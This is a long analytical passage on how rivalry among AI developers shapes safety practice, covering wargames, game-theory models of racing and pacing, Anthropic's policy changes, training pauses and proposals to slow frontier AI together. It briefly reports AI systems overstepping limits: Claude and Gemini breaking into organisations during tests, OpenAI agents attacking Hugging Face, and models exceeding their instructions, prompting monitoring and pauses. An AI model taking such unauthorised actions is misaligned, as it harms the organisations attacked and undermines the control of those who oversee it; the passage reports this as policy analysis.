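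The players form teams representing the United States, China and large technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among projects, including safety. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The teams are trying to reach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another roll decides whether it is safe, and earlier safety work can improve the odds.

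Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but in their own research they tended to ignore it until the end or tried to get others to pay for it. The facilitators asked nearly every team that was about to deploy whether it wanted to delay over safety concerns, and none did. Some games included a pause earlier, before any team had the most advanced AI, and those games often ended better. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often failed because somebody secretly broke them.

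Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, which left a multipolar world. Each system then needed its own safety roll, and one failure led to a bad ending. For example, if three systems each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three were safe was 51%. In the Armstrong model, by comparison, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

These findings are hard to weigh because they rest on the memories of the three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided how players' actions turned out and helped write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also built some of the pattern into the rules. Companies in the game race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and AI advances faster than the designers thought most likely when they created the game.

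Many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Their refusal to delay is more striking if one expects such people to be unusually careful, but they were playing a part. Somebody who believes that technology companies are reckless will probably play one recklessly, so the result may reflect the players' opinion of companies. The approaching end of the game may also have encouraged them to deploy, because a team that waited might never get another turn, whereas a real company can release a delayed product the next year.

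### Applying the results to companies

The head of an AI company has far more than £2 at stake and rarely decides alone. Engineers can object to a release, lawyers can refuse to approve it, and a serious accident could bankrupt the firm. All of this could make a company more careful than a person playing a game. But investors may demand faster growth, and employees who worry about safety may leave. So companies could take either more or fewer risks than the players did.

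Such games are more useful for testing whether a proposed mechanism affects people at all. The best candidate is matching a rival's moves. Strangers playing for small sums did this, and Fernández Domingos and Han note that experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas often find similar behaviour. If developers react the same way, one company's shortcuts will encourage shortcuts elsewhere. Restraint could also spread, since players were less likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had played Safe.

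But after every round, the players saw exactly what their rival had done. A developer usually can't see how much testing a competitor has skipped, and may assume the worst. Independent inspections could make matching more likely to favour safety, though none of these studies tested inspections.

The results for language models are weak evidence of how today's executives would behave. They would matter more if companies started letting such systems decide when a product is ready. The large effect of a short description suggests that a company's instructions to its system could then matter as much as its choice of model.

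Simulated races don't show how often real developers cut back on safety work, or by how much. Measuring that requires looking at what developers have promised, tested, delayed and released.

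## What competition has done to developers' own safeguards

### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind the dangers of its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For example, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft.

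Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It instead lists precautions that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and, separately, precautions that it thinks the whole industry should take. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even a thief backed by a major state couldn't use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development, and produce risk reports that outsiders review. It says it cannot commit to following the industry list on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

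The policy's reasoning resembles Polborn's 2025 model, in which a stricter player only weakens itself. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic names no rival here and says this situation has not arisen yet, so it was preparing for what rivals might do, as players do in a prisoner's dilemma.

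Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the change in a blog post. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A long laboratory trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards on its own, and Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

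Most of these reasons are about speed. A developer that nobody could overtake could wait for the biological study to finish, or for better security to become possible, though it might not want to, since waiting would delay its revenue and whatever good the model would do. Anthropic also didn't claim that its models were safer than it had expected, which would have been the simplest explanation unrelated to competition. So rivalry probably contributed to the change, even though much of the blog post's explanation doesn't mention it.

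People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the new version, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both accounts could be true. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that the *Wall Street Journal* blamed competitive pressure, an explanation thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong. In terms of the two-developer game, the old policy left Anthropic the option to go fast but made it embarrassing to take.

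Less costly parts of the policy have lasted better. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, at what it calls reasonable cost, and version 3.0 of the policy keeps them. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. Anthropic is assessing its own influence here, and its rivals may have had other reasons. But their adoption of similar policies is consistent with the experiment in which players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so.

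### OpenAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version explicitly allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if any other developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause makes some sense for a single developer, because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

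The Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of a model called v3.2 in December 2025 shows how this might begin. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company said the model came close to the best American ones. Its system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, mentions no safety tests before release, though DeepSeek may have run some without publishing them. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so users can remove its safeguards and DeepSeek can't take it back.

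According to Transformer, v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but its release strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners too, since dangerous models would then exist whatever they did. However, the case is weak evidence that competition caused the missing tests. DeepSeek had made no earlier promise to compare the release with, and haste, a small safety team or indifference could also explain the omission.

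In the same week, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Gemini 3, a new model from Google. This shows that a competitor's release can change a company's priorities, but it would count as a case of weaker safeguards only with evidence that the work staff dropped included safety work.

Figures on the resources developers devote to safety would be better evidence, but they are scarce. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety. Without comparable figures from earlier years, it's impossible to tell whether competition has reduced that share.

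The filing in that title is the prospectus Anthropic prepared for investors before its stock-market listing. In it, Anthropic says that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, that the returns on safety spending are unclear, and that new models drive its revenue. This supports the assumption in the Armstrong model that precautions slow a team down. But companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, and Anthropic also says that it expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

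### What restraint has cost

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. It considered them too good at hacking for general release, and until June it let only a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. The group had roughly 50 members, including Apple, Microsoft and Google (Big Technology, *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

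Amodei's estimate is hard to check, and he made it while defending his company against a critic. Anthropic's revenue did grow more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. But thezvi attributes this mainly to models that users disliked, concerns about data retention and a strong new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, so the spring delay is unlikely to be the only cause.

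Big Technology also asks whether developers call a model too dangerous to release in order to advertise its power, or to hide that they lack the computing power to serve the public. OpenAI was planning a similarly restricted release of a cybersecurity product at the time. It may have been adopting Anthropic's caution or copying its marketing, and a limited release would look much the same to outsiders either way.

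The pauses that summer had more obvious causes. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most of this training had resumed by the start of September.

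OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and on 21 August its largest reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI was studying signs of misalignment, and that its extra monitoring, which applied to only part of its internal use, added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored systems. OpenAI paused training again in September. At the end of that month it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series.

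Anthropic kept releasing models during this period. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* dates Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 28 September, the day OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, and a cheaper model to 7 October. thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI's next releases. Anthropic must have been preparing these models long before OpenAI's decision, so there is no sign that it sped up to exploit the gap, but a rival can benefit from a pause just by carrying on as planned.

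### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay, according to Amodei, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

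UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the pause to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

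Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. The delay may also lose more progress than it would have a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If the delayed work would have kept up that pace, Anthropic lost as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks then.

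It's too early to say whether rivals will benefit from the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, but Google must have started work on them well before then. Any effect should show up when the next generation of models arrives.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can verify when training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its public prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure, and it released two updated models on 9 November. The commentary accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but its length and cost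 rest largely on Anthropic's word.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, 11 days after the company listed. In August, Heath had thought that a listed company that did what OpenAI was doing would face a strong market reaction. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI was adding it that day. Attentive investors also already knew about the delay from the prospectus. The rise is therefore weak evidence about whether markets reward caution, but it gives no support to the idea that they make a six-week delay unaffordable.

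### Which explanation fits

Incidents best explain the timing of the summer pauses, since both companies stopped work after their systems had attacked real organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter on pacing AI development, which both companies had endorsed. The letter may have made it easier to pause, but one commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wished that companies would act before a loss of control next time. In the two-developer game, an incident like these can make a company careful by convincing it that it would lose more from going fast than it had thought.

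An incident doesn't always stop a company from releasing new models. Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The four Gemini 4 releases followed that autumn.

Anthropic says that neither its Mythos delay nor its later pre-training delay had such a trigger, but it seems to have believed both times that it was far enough ahead to delay. In the Armstrong model, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, so delays shorter than a company's lead are not evidence against the model.

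OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with it, because OpenAI gave up a release days after Anthropic launched a very strong competitor. A developer that cared only about its position should have hurried to release its model. But a model that exceeds its instructions can also drive away customers and expose its maker to expensive lawsuits, so OpenAI may have acted out of self-interest as well as concern for the public.

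Some critics suspect that companies advertise the dangers of AI to get rules that favour them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself and burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubted this and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe in the danger. Even if they do, Anthropic could still benefit from the rules it supports.

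A stock-market listing could strengthen or weaken a developer's safeguards. It gives the company a reason to look responsible, since incidents frighten investors and regulators, but it also adds shareholders who expect growth. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build the next generation of AI. If that reading is right, the company is prepared to postpone a training run for some weeks, but it would want a rule that also applied to its rivals before accepting a slowdown that might make it lose its place among the leaders.

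### What former staff have said

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Giving up the options is good evidence that he meant it, but weaker evidence that he was right, since one researcher sees only part of what a company does about safety. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also saw serious danger, putting the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

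Former OpenAI employees had made a related complaint in December 2025, after OpenAI said it was researching how to safely develop and deploy AI that can improve itself. Steven Adler wanted the company to commit to not building such a system. Miles Brundage said AI companies had not explained why self-improving AI was good or why the extra risk was justified. In response, OpenAI added a footnote saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The footnote covered only deployment, although Adler had asked about development.

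Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. In October, he defended Anthropic's record more fully in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei listed nine decisions, including the Mythos delay, that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that responsible practices are possible and others come under pressure to adopt them. He says this works only if that developer is at the frontier.

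Much of the critics' objection is to that condition. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this encourages others to race. A company could also set an example from second place, which would put less pressure on its rivals.

Amodei does describe one way competition improves safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, though thezvi points out that some recruits may praise a practice mainly to fit in. The effect also depends on researchers seeing a real difference between employers, and Coxon, who had worked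 at two of them, concluded that neither was responsible.

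## When rivals can slow down together

Developers that keep reacting to one another may be able to slow down together, even though a promise to be careful was worthless in the two-developer game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### A race against a safety threshold

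Each firm picks a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, as fast as it can go, and may change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Even if the firms then pause, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, because the system that is too capable still exists.

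When a firm advances at full speed, its profits grow at rate α and its rival's profits shrink at a smaller rate, β. If both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β. If both stay exactly level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, each firm's profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger.

Suppose both firms start on the threshold, and let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

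P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing forever brings in the hazard λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time. It works like extra discounting, since a firm collects later profits only if it survives that long:

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms when P ≥ R, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises as the firms move further past the threshold, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

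For example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a hazard of 0.9. Pacing lowers each firm's growth by 0.5 but removes the hazard of 0.9, so both firms prefer it. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 to each firm, while racing is worth 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345.

### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

This comparison assumes that both firms pace or both race, but neither firm can choose for the other. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its customers. In the example, this loss is 1.0, which is more than the hazard of 0.9. Slowing down alone reduces the danger only if the firm is in the lead, because the risk depends on the more capable firm.

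Suppose one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader could slow to the speed of safety research and let the rival catch up. If the rival then slows to that speed too, this plan is worth 0.370 to the leader. If the rival keeps racing, the plan is worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 the leader would get by racing from the start. So the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

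Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, shown here with the example's numbers.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

The lower limit is also where both firms start to prefer pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium up to the upper limit. Above the upper limit, a leader gains by pausing at the threshold even if its rival never slows down. A threat to race forever after any breach can sustain pacing between the two limits, but not below the lower one.

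Greater danger, more patience and faster safety research therefore all make restraint easier. But even great danger doesn't guarantee safety. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the firms would give up so much by waiting for it that they keep racing, past a threshold they would have respected had they started closer to it.

Public declarations could help in the middle region, where each firm will pace if it trusts the other to. They can't help in the lowest region, where a firm would rather race even if it were sure its rival would pace. The model counts only the firms' own expected loss as hazard, so a disaster that would kill many people but leave the companies solvent would not count. It also assumes that both firms agree on the size of the hazard, which real developers may not.

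### Hidden progress and the value of information

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how fast the other is moving, but a developer's most capable model is often available only to its own staff. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks the truce can race unseen for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

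In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Racing in secret is worth 0.377 if the lag is 0.25 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. The two options are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can last at any lag.

This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams take more risks when they know more. But those teams choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival's carelessness. Firms in the Fudenberg and Koh model benefit from knowing what a rival is doing now because they can still respond.

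Both effects could occur. Publishing a precise ranking just before a final sprint would resemble the Armstrong race, but monthly inspection reports on whether anyone has sped up would make cheating less attractive. A good monitoring scheme might therefore show whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace without showing exactly how close together they are.

### What a common rule could change

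In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to quantify the difference between racing and slowing down together. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

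| | Capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule sets the same research share for everybody, at the level that maximizes the three firms' total payoff. Without a limit on delay, the rule nearly shuts down capability research, and progress continues mainly because the supply of computing power doubles every six months. If every developer also spent 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1% under the common rule and 53.6% in a race.

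Developers race for two reasons. They compete for commercial leadership, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Each developer also counts only a third of the danger it creates, because its two rivals bear the rest. Gan measures the strength of these incentives by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a developer accepts it.

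| Forces at work | Hazard reduction needed per month | Capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each developer first has to account for all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

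The two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger treats every reward for speed as if it were three times as large, including the prize for leadership (3 × 2.75 = 8.25). Either force alone produces a much slower race, so a policy could do a lot of good by removing just one. For example, liability that made each developer bear the full cost of its own risks would help greatly in this model even if competition stayed as fierce.

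These results depend on judgments about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the market must reward speed to make them do so. So the model can't show that real developers would race this fast.

If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. In that case, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. If the race carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, impatience and the shared danger are enough in the model to push developers past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though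 these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow anybody down. The model also counts danger only until the end of the takeoff period, which makes delay look better than it is if later systems remain hard to control.

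### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan finds that restraint by one developer reduces danger much less than a common rule does. This is compatible with the view of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a safety-first government project could make private firms more cautious, because firms could become more cautious and still leave much more danger than a common rule would.

If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. But the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, and that drop is 27% of the reduction under a common rule. By the model's formula, the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted, so most of the benefit comes from the restrained developer creating almost no danger itself. The other two can still cause a catastrophe.

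When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for leadership is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is small. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore have led its rivals to slow down or speed up, and in this model neither response would remove much of the danger.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, its 1,386 signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI. They wanted the means to slow down, such as ways to check what others are doing, rather than an immediate pause.

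On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said that commercial incentives made the risks more acute and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to improve alignment. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, developers meet the condition that Gan's case for delay depends on.

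His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to accept outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

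Fudenberg and Koh see embedded evaluators as a way to shorten how long a developer can race unseen. That works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei's plan would let evaluators publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, but the company could remove material that was sensitive for security, legal or business reasons. A company would consider its progress on an unreleased model commercially sensitive, but a rival would need to know about that progress before agreeing to slow down.

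On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The companies also don't have to publish the audit results, so the accord may do little to reassure developers about their rivals.

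Audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, all three would race harder, devoting the rest of their computing power to capability research. The risk would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, a slightly larger drop than when a single developer almost stops. But the accord doesn't require a fivefold increase in safety work. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its speed.

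### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers voluntary rules insufficient because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and he wants authorities to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use.

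Two of his five principles concern speed. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. The wait would give researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

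The other principle would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until their safety measures were good enough. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but would let an agency set the levels. The principle resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, except that a regulator rather than a rival would enforce it.

A waiting period slows development much less than Gan's common rule does. If a developer built five new models during the takeoff period and waited 90 days after each, the waits would add at most about 15 months, and probably less, because older models could keep helping with research. The unrestricted common rule adds 51 months.

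A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to show that it had reliable protections for each level before moving up, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI's leaders also want common safety rules, because a careful company would otherwise lose to careless ones. But they didn't describe the government's role or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

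They suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which reflects how accurately it predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to support a common limit, because each developer has to know whether its rivals are complying.

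### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

When competitors agree to hold back a product, antitrust authorities usually suspect them of trying to raise prices or avoid the expense of competing. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had raised. Amodei thinks coordination between companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

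The suspicion has some basis. Gan's common rule gives the three firms the largest joint payoff, and a cartel would choose a rule the same way. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor cited by UA.News, thinks a slowdown would suit the developers because each more capable model costs far more than the last. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that a slowdown would benefit everybody else. It could still benefit the public by lowering the risk of catastrophe.

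One reply is to restrict what competitors may agree on. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them. He would separate agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A law firm he cites says that even the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. A pace set by legislation would carry less antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement.

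### Would it protect the leading companies?

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that leading developers with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also objects that Amodei gives a regulator great power over AI without explaining what would restrain the regulator's own officials.

Amodei answers the first complaint by applying his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. He doesn't say where the cutoff is, which would determine whether start-ups and developers of open models had to comply. Critics gained another argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state rules. Amodei writes in his November essay that states should be free to demand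 more.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He thinks companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI rules are being argued over in public, and most people distrust the industry. His point is reasonable for now, but it is less reassuring about the years after a law passes, when public attention may move on while the companies' lawyers remain involved.

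The effect on incumbents also depends on the type of rule. Audits take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's, while a speed limit at the frontier mostly holds back the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it catches up, so a leader that slows down gives up its lead.

Gan's model also offers a solution that critics who fear concentration may prefer. If every developer published its capability research immediately, each developer's work would advance all of them and expose all of them to the same danger, so nobody could get ahead. Developers would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read what they did publish.

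### Would it hand the lead to China?

Some critics think Amodei's plans are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a law banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

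The same concern limits the slowdown Amodei does support. According to Qubit, he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and he wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

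Amodei's limit is tight, because he estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In Gan's baseline, halving capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about four months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. Using up a full 12-month lead lowers it to 47%. Lowering it to 5.8% takes more than four years of delay, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. If these numbers are roughly right, a slowdown by American companies alone could remove a substantial part of the danger, but most of it would remain unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

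## Rivalry between states and the pressure to automate defence

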